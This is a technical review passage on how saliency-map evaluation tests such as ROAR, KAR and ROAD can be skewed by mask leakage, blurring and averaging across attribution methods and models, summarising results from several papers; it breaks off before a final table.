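One weakness of ROAR, which Srinivas and Fleuret mentioned in passing, is that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that this clue can be very strong.

They computed masks for CIFAR-10 images and trained a network, ResNet-18, on the masks alone. Each mask marked the pixels to be deleted according to a saliency map but contained none of the image itself. With masks from SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients, the network's accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. The shape of a mask, such as the outline of a horse, can be good evidence of the image's class.

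In ROAR the new network can see the mask, because all the deleted pixels have the same colour. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to detect which pixels had been replaced, and it was almost never wrong. They describe the consequence with an identity from information theory:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Mutual information, written I( ; ), is how much we learn about one thing from knowing another. The left side is how much we learn about the class C from the altered image x′, and this largely determines the retrained network's accuracy. The first term on the right is how much we learn about the class from the image when we already know the mask M, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second term is how much we learn about the class from the mask alone. The third is how much the mask would add once we had seen the altered image. If the mask is plainly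 visible in the image, the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

The leak raises accuracy whether the tester removes or keeps the top pixels. High accuracy is bad in ROAR and good in KAR, so the leak makes a map look worse than it should in ROAR and better than it should in KAR. For SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients, the retrained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.94% with the top 10% of pixels removed and 74.95% with the top 50% removed. Removing the additional 40% did not lower accuracy, presumably because the mask made up for the lost pixels.

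This may help explain why SmoothGrad did so badly in 2019, but not why the squared averages did so well. A leak gives the new network extra information, which can raise its accuracy, and the squared averages did well because accuracy was so low. If anything, their masks leaked too little information to keep accuracy up.

### How ROAD hides the mask

Rong and colleagues' remedy is to fill each gap with something that looks like the rest of the image. Their test, ROAD, works as follows:

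1. Compute a map for each test image and delete the top-ranked pixels.
2. For each deleted pixel, write an equation that makes it a weighted mean of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones have a weight of 1/12 each.
3. Solve all the equations together, since many of the neighbours are missing too.
4. Add a little random noise, with σ = 0.1, so that a network can't recognise the exact averages.
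5. Measure the accuracy of the original network on the filled-in images, without retraining.
6. Repeat at other removal rates, and again with the lowest-ranked pixels deleted first.

If a single missing pixel has four side neighbours with the value 0.6 and four diagonal neighbours with the value 0.3, the fill is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12, or 0.5. This method works because neighbouring pixels are so similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between pixels that share a side is 0.89.

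Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because, with the neighbour fill, it made little difference to how methods ranked. They ranked eight methods with and without retraining, and the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.84 when they removed the most important pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least important first. With a single filler colour, the correlations had been 0.15 and 0.09. Dropping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

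### SmoothGrad moves to the top

The eight methods were Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each alone and with the three kinds of averaging. The plain gradient wasn't among them. For the Integrated Gradients family, with retraining and up to half of the pixels removed, the rankings on CIFAR-10 were:

| Fill and order of removal | Best | 2nd | 3rd | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour, most important first (ROAR) | Unaveraged | VarGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | SmoothGrad |
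| One colour, least important first (KAR) | SmoothGrad | Unaveraged | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
| Neighbour fill, most important first | SmoothGrad | Unaveraged | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
| Neighbour fill, least important first | SmoothGrad | Unaveraged | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |

When the most important pixels were removed first, hiding the mask moved SmoothGrad from last place to first. The two orders of removal then gave the same ranking.

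The top row shows the original ROAR procedure, in which the unaveraged map beats both squared averages. Hooker and colleagues had found the reverse on ImageNet. With half the pixels removed, accuracy fell to 58.34% for SmoothGrad-Squared of Integrated Gradients, but only to 72.03% for the unaveraged map. So part of the 2019 result disappeared when Rong and colleagues had changed only the images and the network. This may be because the outline of a whole object reveals more about its class when there are only ten classes. That can't be the full explanation, because the squared averages still did worse after the neighbour fill had made the outlines hard to see.

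Guided Backprop behaved differently. In ROAD itself, without retraining, the best methods included SmoothGrad of Integrated Gradients, unaveraged Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad-Squared of Guided Backprop. The paper names VarGrad of Guided Backprop among the best methods and then, a sentence later, among those that did badly in both orders. The second mention may be a slip for SmoothGrad of Guided Backprop, which did do badly, as these accuracies from ROAD show:

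| SmoothGrad of | Most important half removed (lower is better) | Least important half removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 45.63 | 80.97 |
| Guided Backprop | 64.82 | 59.69 |

For Guided Backprop, removing the half of the pixels ranked less important did more damage than removing the half ranked more important. A plausible reason is that negative scores were ranked last. That makes sense for Integrated Gradients, where negative scores mark evidence against the class, but they don't have that meaning in Guided Backprop. If this is the reason, squaring the scores would discard useful information for Integrated Gradients but fix a faulty ranking for Guided Backprop.

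### How far to trust the new order

Rong and colleagues suggest that the leak causes much of the disagreement between the two orders of removal. Their main results support this, but the appendix has results that don't fit as well. They repeated the tests with a third fill, from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce realistic images, and with a ResNet-50 on the larger photographs of Food 101. The table shows the rank correlation between removing the most important and the least important pixels first:

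| Fill | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, not retrained | Food 101, retrained | Food 101, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
| Neighbours | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| GAN | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.44 |

The GAN hid the mask best, as measured by a network used to detect replaced pixels. If the leak were the main problem, the GAN should have produced the most agreement, but on CIFAR-10 it produced much less than the neighbour fill. Rong and colleagues point out that the GAN adds false details and fails when most of the image is missing, which may explain the lower agreement.

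The results on Food 101 are more worrying for anyone who uses ROAD. In the recommended version, with the neighbour fill and no retraining, the two orders of removal did not agree at all, and filling with a single colour gave better agreement. The ROAD paper calls this a slight decrease and explains that the methods' curves were so close together that small differences could change the ranking. That may well be true, but it also means that ROAD is little help in deciding which average is best on those photographs. The paper adds that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a map could be good at finding unimportant pixels and poor at finding important ones.

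The neighbour fill has its own bias. It favours maps with connected masks because it can restore a scattered pixel almost perfectly but not the middle of a large block.

### Where the tests agree

Plain SmoothGrad beat the squared averages whenever testers kept the top pixels and retrained the network, on both large photographs and small images. Hooker and colleagues' KAR results showed this for gradient maps, and Rong and colleagues' results showed it for Integrated Gradients. Results differed when testers removed the top pixels. The squared averages won by a wide margin on ImageNet but lost to an unaveraged map on CIFAR-10.

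The scores in these tests also depended on the base estimator. In the 2019 experiment, squared averages did worst with Integrated Gradients and best with Guided Backprop. The pattern was stronger in ROAD, where squaring hurt Integrated Gradients and helped Guided Backprop. It is therefore hard to defend a general claim that SmoothGrad-Squared is better or worse than SmoothGrad without naming the map being averaged.

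Srinivas and Fleuret, Mundhenk and colleagues, and Rong and colleagues all used convolutional networks. Cai and colleagues also used a transformer but did not test a squared average. The most direct comparison of the two averages on a transformer is the single-pixel deletion test by Mehrpanah and colleagues. SmoothGrad-Squared and SmoothGrad almost tied in that test, with a much smaller gap than in the ROAR test on ResNet-50.

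## 2019 to 2026: averaging across different methods and models

Noise averaging averages the maps that one method produces for many noisy copies of an image. From 2019, researchers also averaged the maps that different methods produce for the same image, and later the maps of different models. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, took the idea from ensemble learning, where the average prediction of several models is often more accurate than a single model's. They prove a similar result for maps, but they measure error as squared distance from a true map, so the proof doesn't apply to removal tests.

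### Ways of combining maps

Different methods score pixels on different scales, so without rescaling, the map with the largest numbers would dominate the average. For photographs, Rieger and Hansen drop the negative scores and scale each map so that its scores sum to 1. *MESD*, a paper on fairness by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), keeps the signs and divides each map by the sum of its absolute scores. Keeping the signs is risky if the methods use them differently, as the gradient and Integrated Gradients do.

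Suppose three methods score three pixels, and each map sums to 1. Method 1 gives pixels A, B and C the scores 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Methods 2 and 3 both give 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35. The pixel that comes first depends on how one combines them:

| Way of combining | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, each map summing to 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | A |
| Mean, each map rescaled to a maximum of 1 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.54 | B |
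| Weighted mean (20%, 40%, 40%) | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.29 | B |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | B |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | 1.41 | 2.47 | 1.77 | B |
| Rank vote | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | B |

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) describes several of these rules as ways of finding the map closest to all the members. The mean has the smallest total squared distance to them, and the median has the smallest total absolute distance. For rankings, the paper mentions the Kemeny-Young rule from voting theory, which picks the order that contradicts the members on the fewest pairs. Here that order is B, C, A, which contradicts method 1 on two pairs and the other methods on none. One method's extreme score can decide a mean, but each method counts only once in a rank vote. Three pixels have only six possible orders, but an ImageNet photograph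 has about 50,000 pixels, which is far too many to check every order, so a practical rank vote needs a simpler rule.

Rieger and Hansen's second rule, AGG-Var, divides the mean by the standard deviation to lower the score of pixels on which the methods disagree. (They call the plain mean AGG-Mean.) To avoid dividing by nearly zero, they add a constant, ten times the average standard deviation, to each pixel's standard deviation. This makes the divisor almost the same for every pixel, so AGG-Var as they ran it is close to a plain mean. In the example, adding the constant puts A back in first place.

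### What averaging guarantees

Rieger and Hansen assume that a true map T exists. Let E₁ to E_J be the maps from J methods and Ē their mean. The error of member j splits into two parts:

Eⱼ − T = (Ē − T) + (Eⱼ − Ē)

Squaring gives

‖Eⱼ − T‖² = ‖Ē − T‖² + ‖Eⱼ − Ē‖² + 2(Ē − T)·(Eⱼ − Ē)

The members' differences from their own mean add up to zero, so the last term disappears when we average over the members. Rearranging gives

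‖Ē − T‖² = (1/J) Σⱼ ‖Eⱼ − T‖² − (1/J) Σⱼ ‖Eⱼ − Ē‖²

The squared error of the mean map, measured against a target map T, equals the average squared error of the individual maps minus their variance. If T is zero, this is the identity that links SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

Suppose the true map is (1, 0) and the two maps being averaged are (1.4, 0.2) and (0.8, −0.4). Each has a squared error of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Their mean, (1.1, −0.1), has a squared error of 0.02. The difference of 0.18 equals each map's squared distance from the mean.

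The squared error of the mean is never larger than the average squared error of its members, but it can be larger than that of the best member. Suppose the correct map is (1, 0) and the members are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their errors are 0 and 2, which average 1. The mean is (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.5. This is lower than the average but higher than the first member's error, and averaging has turned that member's correct ranking into a tie. Bhatt and colleagues prove a similar bound for ordinary distance and conclude that aggregation does better than one explanation function alone, but this is true only in comparison with the members' average error.

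Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the members share. Suppose both members in the first example also score the second pixel 0.5 too high. They become (1.4, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.1), and their mean is (1.1, 0.4). The spread is still 0.18, but the error of the mean rises from 0.02 to 0.17. The second member's error is only 0.05, so using it alone would be more accurate than averaging. If we added many more members with the same bias, and their other errors cancelled, the mean would approach (1, 0.5), which is still 0.5 too high on the second pixel.

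In practice, the averaged methods are likely to share errors. All five methods in Rieger and Hansen's average use gradients or a modified form of them, and three (the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) are computed from ordinary gradients of the same network.

It is also unclear which T the members are estimating. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, while Integrated Gradients describes the difference from a baseline, so a map that described one perfectly would describe the other poorly. The algebra holds for any T, so it can't be used to determine which one applies.

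### Why removal scores are different

The guarantee depends on squared distance, whereas a removal score depends on the order of the pixels and on how the network responds when they are removed. Averaging the maps does not average the pixel orders or the network's responses in the same way.

Suppose one method gives three pixels the scores (0.6, 0, 0.4) and another gives (0, 0.6, 0.4). Their mean is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which ranks the third pixel first, although neither method did. If deleting either of the first two pixels lowers the class score by 5 and deleting the third doesn't change it, then each method scores 5 on a test that deletes only the top-ranked pixel, and their mean scores 0. In other cases, the mean can score higher than every method it averages.

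Rieger and Hansen's experiments on ImageNet had mostly good results for the mean. They divided each photograph into about 300 segments with an algorithm that follows visible boundaries, then replaced the segments with an uninformative baseline, highest-ranked first, without retraining. The score is the area over the resulting curve, as in Samek and colleagues' test, and higher is better. The members were the gradient, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM:

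| Network | Average of the five scores | Best single method | AGG-Mean | AGG-Var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 76.5 | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.9 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.9 | 80.9 (Guided Backprop) | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG-19 | 83.1 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 73.8 | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 76.7 |

AGG-Mean beat the average score by about three to four points on every network. Its lead over the best single method ranged from zero to 3.3 points. It only tied with Guided Backprop on ResNet-50, although Rieger and Hansen say that both averages surpassed every method on every network. The best argument for averaging here is that no single method was best on every network, so someone with a new network wouldn't know which to choose.

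They also tried every pair of methods on ResNet-101, and each pair's mean map scored better than the two methods did on average. They say this confirms the theory. The result is useful, but it doesn't follow from the theory, which is about squared distance.

Rieger and Hansen hid random sets of pixels in two collections of small images, MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing, and measured how well the total score of the hidden pixels correlated with the fall in the output. On FashionMNIST the averages did best, but on MNIST AGG-Mean only matched Guided Backprop. They suggest that methods disagree less on easy tasks, so there is less for averaging to remove.

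### Maps that are harder to manipulate

The most convincing gain in the same paper is in stability. An attacker can make a photograph's saliency map resemble that of another image by changing the photograph so slightly that it looks the same and the network gives the same answer. Rieger and Hansen ran this attack on 100 images with VGG-16, assuming the attacker knew which maps were in the average.

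The attack raised the correlation with the target map by 0.77 for Guided Backprop, 0.81 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and 0.74 for the gradient, but by 0.54 for the mean of the three. The overlap among the top 10% of pixels rose by at least 0.40 for each method and by 0.24 for the mean. The mean was therefore harder to manipulate than any of the three methods alone, but the attack still moved it substantially toward the target.

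Resistance to attack doesn't directly show whether the original map was faithful. Bhatt and colleagues treat low sensitivity, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, as a separate goal from high faithfulness and low complexity. They prove that the sensitivity of a weighted mean of explanations is at most the weighted average of their individual sensitivities. They prove no comparable result for faithfulness, which they call "even harder to aggregate".

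They also claim that the least sensitive mixture puts all the weight on one member, but this isn't true in general. If a small change to the image raises a pixel's score by 1 in one map and lowers it by 1 in the other, the pixel's score in an equal mixture of the two doesn't change.

Averaging can also make a map harder to read. Bhatt and colleagues measure complexity as the entropy of the pixels' shares of the total absolute score. The maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have only one nonzero score, so their complexity is zero. Their mean, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest complexity possible for two pixels, ln 2, or about 0.69.

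Bhatt and colleagues give two procedures that search for a combined map no more complex than any member. One moves pixel by pixel between each member and the mean while the complexity falls. The other searches for the simplest mixture of each pair of maps, then repeats this with the results. In the two-pixel example, a map with zero complexity can have only one non-zero score, so these procedures return one of the original maps rather than a mixture.

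### Weights chosen for each image

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose a new set of non-negative weights, summing to 1, for every image. Their method has a big advantage over the earlier work because it doesn't need a true map. They choose the weights to minimise a quantity they can measure on the network, such as infidelity, the squared error from using a map to predict how much the class score will fall.

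For example, suppose covering a patch lowers the class score by 4. One map predicts a drop of 3 and another predicts 6, so their squared errors are 1 and 4. An equal average predicts 4.5, with a squared error of 0.25. Weights of ⅔ on the first map and ⅓ on the second predict exactly 4. With many patches, no mixture will predict every drop exactly, but a standard optimisation method (quadratic programming) finds the weights with the smallest average squared error.

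The error identity also holds for weighted means, with the weighted average infidelity of the members in place of their distance from T. With the best weights, the mean is guaranteed to be at least as good as its best member, because putting all the weight on that member is one of the options. This guarantee holds exactly only for the patches used to choose the weights. For new patches, Decker and colleagues prove that the gap to the best possible weights shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, where m is the number of test deletions. They used 50 deletions to choose the weights and 200 new ones to evaluate the result.

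These are the infidelities for seven methods on 500 ImageNet photographs, where lower is better. DeiT and Swin are transformers:

| Network | Best single method | Plain mean | Weights chosen for low infidelity | Weights chosen for low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 | 2.678 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 | 2.956 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 | 0.483 |
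| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 | 0.407 |
| Swin | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 | 0.366 |

The plain mean scored worse than the best single method on all five networks, though only slightly on MobileNetV2. With weights chosen for low infidelity, the average scored 7 to 13% better than the best single method. With weights chosen only for stability, it scored better only on Swin, and barely, so a more stable map was not usually more faithful by this measure.

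A second experiment used only methods based on gradients. On ResNet-18, Decker and colleagues reported three measures, all of which are better when lower. The infidelity here comes from replacing patches with the image's mean value, and the ROAD column shows the change in the network's confidence after removing the top 20% of pixels:

| Map | Average sensitivity | Infidelity | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
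| Guided Backprop | 0.483 | 3.10 | −4.86 |
| Plain mean | 0.529 | 3.23 | −3.98 |
| Weights for low infidelity | 0.471 | 2.78 | −4.50 |
| Weights for low sensitivity | 0.410 | 2.93 | −5.48 |
| Weights for both | 0.427 | 2.80 | −5.41 |

Here the weights for stability also lowered infidelity compared with Guided Backprop, so stability and infidelity can improve together. But on ROAD, the map with the lowest infidelity scored worse than Guided Backprop, while the most stable map scored better. Choosing a mixture by infidelity alone would therefore give a different result from choosing by ROAD alone.

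Stability can be a misleading goal, because a method can be stable when its maps reflect little of what the network has learned. Guided Backprop was the most stable single method on ResNet-18 in this table, and its maps also hardly change when someone randomises the network's weights.

Optimised weights can also make maps harder to compare. Decker and colleagues found that a method's weight often ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 from one image to the next, so two maps from the same network can be mixtures of quite different methods. They also found that the weights for one network didn't suit another. They take these findings as evidence that no single method works everywhere.

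The same procedure can combine versions of one method. Decker and colleagues applied it to six versions of LIME, which hides regions of an image and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. The versions differed in the shape of the regions and in how strongly they limited the number of regions marked important. When the object was small, the procedure sensibly gave more weight to versions that highlighted few regions. The user therefore doesn't have to choose one setting for every photograph.

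### When the optimiser can draw its own map

The method of Decker and colleagues can only combine existing maps. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) instead create the masks they average. Their method, Faithfulness-guided Ensemble Interpretation, optimises five masks for one network, which replace 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the image. Each mask after the first keeps only part of the region kept by the one before it. The final map is the average of the five masks, and no other attribution method is used.

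The masks were chosen to score well on insertion, a test that starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. On ResNet-50, without further constraints, the averaged map scored 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method.

But the optimisation exploited the network. When Zhang and McMillan started from a black image, the same kind of optimisation made ResNet-50 predict the requested class for 97.1% of targets. They then switched off the internal channels that had supported the network's answer on the intact photograph. The unconstrained map kept 82% of its insertion score, while the established methods in their main comparison kept 38 to 46%, so most of the unconstrained map's score came through parts of the network that had contributed little to the original answer.

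ClipGrad, the proposed remedy, blocks optimisation steps that would move the network's internal activations away from their values on the intact photograph. With the strict version, the insertion score fell to 0.590, the share that survived fell to 42%, and black images produced the target class only 0.1% of the time. The check depends on which channels the tester switches off, and switching them off can itself create unnatural activations. Even so, the unconstrained map is strong evidence that a misleading map can get an excellent score on a pixel test.

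### Adding noise to the weights

NoiseGrad averages maps over noisy copies of the network instead of noisy copies of the image:

(1/K) × Σₖ M(x; θₖ)

Here θₖ is the k-th noisy copy of the network's weights. FusionGrad adds noise to both the image and the weights:

(1/(nK)) × Σⱼ Σₖ M(x + εⱼ; θₖ)

The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, so adding noise to the image doesn't change the saliency map, but adding noise to the weights does. If the weight noise averages to zero, the averaged map equals the original weights, and the extra computation is wasted. In a deep network, changing the weights can also switch ReLUs on or off, so the average may differ from the original gradient. Each map in the average explains a slightly different network from the one in use.

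Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replace much of this sampling with a formula in a family of methods they call Semantic Pullbacks. On the ordinary backward pass, a ReLU multiplies the signal by 1 if its input z was positive and by 0 if it was negative. If zero-mean normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to z, the average multiplier is Φ(z/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Semantic Pullbacks use this soft multiplier on the backward pass and leave the forward pass unchanged.

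In the earlier example of a single ReLU at 0.1 with noise of 0.2, the formula gives Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, the same as SmoothGrad. For a deep network the formula is an approximation, because it treats the ReLUs as independent. Suppose a signal passes through two ReLUs that are each on in half of the noisy copies and always switch on together. The correct average is ½, but the formula multiplies the signal by ½ twice, which gives ¼.

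Satkiewicz and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. The correlation in the table is between the total score of hidden patches and the fall in the network's output, so higher is better. Lower is better in the other columns:

| Method | Infidelity | Correlation | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83.3 | 0.241 | 0.952 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.331 | 0.639 |
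| FusionGrad | 58.5 | 0.344 | 0.855 |
| Soft multiplier, one backward pass | 6.0 | 0.389 | 0.119 |
| Soft multiplier with image noise | 8.1 | 0.326 | 0.220 |
| Soft multiplier with image and weight noise | 10.1 | 0.306 | 0.362 |

FusionGrad had somewhat lower infidelity than SmoothGrad but was less stable, so fidelity and stability again moved in opposite directions. The soft multiplier beat both methods with a single pass, and adding noise to it made every number in the table worse. So on this network, averaging over random copies didn't help once the backward pass was soft.

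The drop in infidelity from 83 to 6 probably exaggerates the improvement, because infidelity depends on the overall size of the scores as well as their pattern. The correlation, which doesn't depend on size, rose from 0.241 to 0.389. Across three networks, five measures and four kinds of explanation, softening or a related change to the backward pass improved the result in 46 of 60 comparisons, worsened it in 7 and had no clear effect in 7.

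### Averages over several models

NoiseGrad's networks are all close to the original, but some averages combine explanations from very different models. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, trained three models on each of five data tables with columns such as age or income. The models were a neural network, a random forest (a large set of decision trees) and a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a case by the most similar known cases. They explained each model with its own method, scaled the explanations to the same length and took the mean. If one model predicted the opposite class, they reversed the signs of its explanation first.

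They measured robustness as the average rank correlation between the explanation of a case and the explanations of similar cases:

| Data | Mean of the three | Neural network | Random forest | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 74.6 | 85.0 | 88.7 | 61.1 |
| Bank | 65.8 | 78.7 | 73.5 | 52.3 |
| HELOC | 77.9 | 84.2 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| Cancer | 84.9 | 98.4 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| White wine | 66.7 | 93.0 | 66.6 | 69.6 |

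The mean was less robust than the neural network's own explanation every time, and on the wine data it was barely better than the worst member. Vascotto and colleagues call the mean a "conservative and trustworthy explainer" because it includes several models' reasoning. They didn't test whether it was faithful to any of those models.

They do point out that the mean can make a feature look irrelevant even though every model uses it. For example, if three models give a feature scores of 1, 1 and −2, the mean is 0.

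In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) go further and claim that some averaging over models is unavoidable. They prove that a ranking of correlated features can't be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking gives the order in which the model itself uses the features, a stable one stays the same after retraining with different random numbers, and a complete one has no ties.

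The proof is short. Suppose a lender trains a model twice on income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. The two resulting models are equally accurate, but one relies more on income and the other relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and if it is also stable, it has to use the same order for both models. The ranking is then wrong about one of the models.

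The conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions, since no fixed ranking can describe two models that differ. It matters more how often equally good models differ in this way, and Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They also checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but this doesn't establish whether the assumptions fit a real model.

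Their remedy, DASH, trains many models and averages the absolute importance of each feature. It reports a tie when two features are interchangeable, which gives up completeness. If the gap between two features has mean Δ and standard deviation σ across models, they recommend at least 2.71σ²/Δ² models, or 11 models when Δ is half of σ. The factor 2.71 is 1.645², which leaves about a 5% chance of getting the order wrong if the average gap is normally distributed.

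The theorem concerns rankings for a whole model, and DASH doesn't produce a map for each image. But the same contradiction arises for any two pixels that equally accurate networks rank in opposite orders, and neighbouring pixels in photographs are often highly correlated.

### Which model the average explains

In the lending example, averaging across models might give income and the debt ratio equal importance. That fairly describes what this kind of training tends to produce, but it is wrong for a model that uses mostly income. An applicant rejected by that model would want to know about the model that made the decision.

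In one case, the average does explain a definite model. Taking a gradient is linear, so the mean of several networks' gradients is exactly the gradient of their mean class score. If a hospital bases its diagnoses on the mean score of ten networks, the mean gradient map explains the score it uses. The same is true of Integrated Gradients if all the networks share a baseline. It isn't generally true if each map is separately rescaled, squared, or converted to absolute values before averaging, and most of the averages here involve at least one of these steps.

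If the hospital uses only one of the ten networks, averaging their maps can hide a fault in that network. Suppose it relies on a label in the corner of the scan, while the other nine rely on the diseased tissue. The label's score in the mean map would be about a tenth of its score in that network's own map.

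## 2019 to 2026: blurred masks score well whatever they explain

In 2019 a NeurIPS reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper expected a coarse map to remove whole objects, as SmoothGrad-Squared did. Grad-CAM, for example, might score a photograph on a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which is too coarse to single out individual pixels. Another reviewer worried that ROAR favours one "style" of map, coarse or fine, regardless of how the map relates to the network. One more experiment would have satisfied that reviewer, either a test of Grad-CAM or one with a "patch extraction" step that makes all the maps equally coarse before the deletion. The chairs accepted the paper after an extensive and controversial discussion and asked for significant changes, but the published results include no coarse map.

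Later results support the worry that blurred masks score well regardless of what they explain. Grad-CAM++ scored close to the best squared average when Mundhenk and colleagues tested it, and in 2021 a plain smoothing filter alone raised a map's ROAR score.

### Smoothing one method's maps

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) proposed InputIBA in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. The method mixes noise into the image and searches for the mask that lets through as little of the image as possible while the network still predicts the same class. The maps are finely detailed because each pixel gets its own value.

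In their ROAR test on CIFAR-10, accuracy with Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and a related method called DeepSHAP did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. It dropped much sooner with InputIBA, with its predecessor IBA, with Grad-CAM, and with Extremal Perturbations, which searches for a smooth mask. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations did slightly better than the other two. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this was because their maps were smooth, and when they smoothed the InputIBA maps and repeated the test, the gap closed.

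They took this as reassurance that all four methods find important pixels, and they may be right. But the smoothing step did not use the network, so the original gap was poor evidence that Grad-CAM had captured more of what the network does.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how tightly each map's scores concentrate inside a box drawn around the object, which penalises maps that spread out. On this test, where higher is better, InputIBA scored 0.476 and Grad-CAM 0.283, reversing their earlier order. This test doesn't measure faithfulness either, but the reversal suggests that the style of the map strongly influenced both results.

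### A rectangle in a random place

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a workshop paper first posted in 2023, studied the effect directly. They began with two rankings that use no information about the network. One deletes random pixels. The other deletes a single rectangle of the same total area, in a random place. They ran ROAR with both on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. These are the accuracies in per cent, where lower is better:

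| Share of the image removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

At the highest rate, the rectangle beats random pixels by almost 57 points, even though neither ranking explains anything. So beating random pixels is by itself weak evidence for a method whose masks are more connected than random pixels.

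The rectangle does so much damage because it leaves no surviving pixels near its centre. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that the new network can more or less fill in scattered gaps from the pixels around them. If a tester deletes half of the pixels at random, each deleted pixel has a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.5⁸) that at least one of its eight neighbours survives. Even with 90% deleted, about 92% of the deleted pixels still have a surviving pixel within two steps.

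The rectangle also has an advantage because photographers tend to put the bird in the middle of the image. Any rectangle that covers more than half of an image must contain its centre, since each side has to be longer than half of the image's corresponding side. At 90% removal, a rectangle with the same proportions as the image leaves only narrow strips at the edges, about 11 pixels in total across a width of 224. At high removal rates, the rectangle is therefore related to where the birds are, even though it doesn't depend on the network.

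The rectangle's results on CUB-200 can be compared only roughly with the 2019 results on Birdsnap, the other bird collection, because the collections and the training differ. At a removal rate of 90%, the rectangle cut accuracy to 9% of the level after removing random pixels, while SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient cut it to 33%. At 10%, SmoothGrad-Squared cut accuracy further, to 71% against 87% for the rectangle. A meaningless mask can most easily match the large gaps at high removal rates, which made the squared averages famous, so the smaller gaps at 10% are more interesting.

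### Blurring finished maps

Song and colleagues then blurred ordinary saliency maps with two standard filters before ranking the pixels. A Gaussian filter replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. A maximum filter, which they call max-pooling, replaces each score with the highest score in the 3-by-3 square around the pixel.

A single row of nine pixels shows what the maximum filter does to a mask. The filter here looks one pixel to each side:

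| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| After the filter | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Deleting the three highest-scoring pixels removes pixels 2, 5 and 8 from the original row, but pixels 1, 2 and 3 after filtering. The filtered mask keeps the pixels with the second and third highest original scores and deletes two pixels with scores of 2 and 1 instead. Filtering lowers the mask's total variation, the number of places where a deleted pixel sits next to a surviving one, from 6 to 1.

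In two dimensions the differences can be much larger. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a random mask that removes 10% of the pixels has about 18,000 such borders, while a single square of the same area has about 280.

The experiment covered CUB-200, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of small photographs of house numbers. Song and colleagues used nine maps, including some baselines, and removal rates of 10, 30 and 50%, which makes 81 comparisons for each filter. They trained five networks for each result. The table shows how often filtering improved the mean score:

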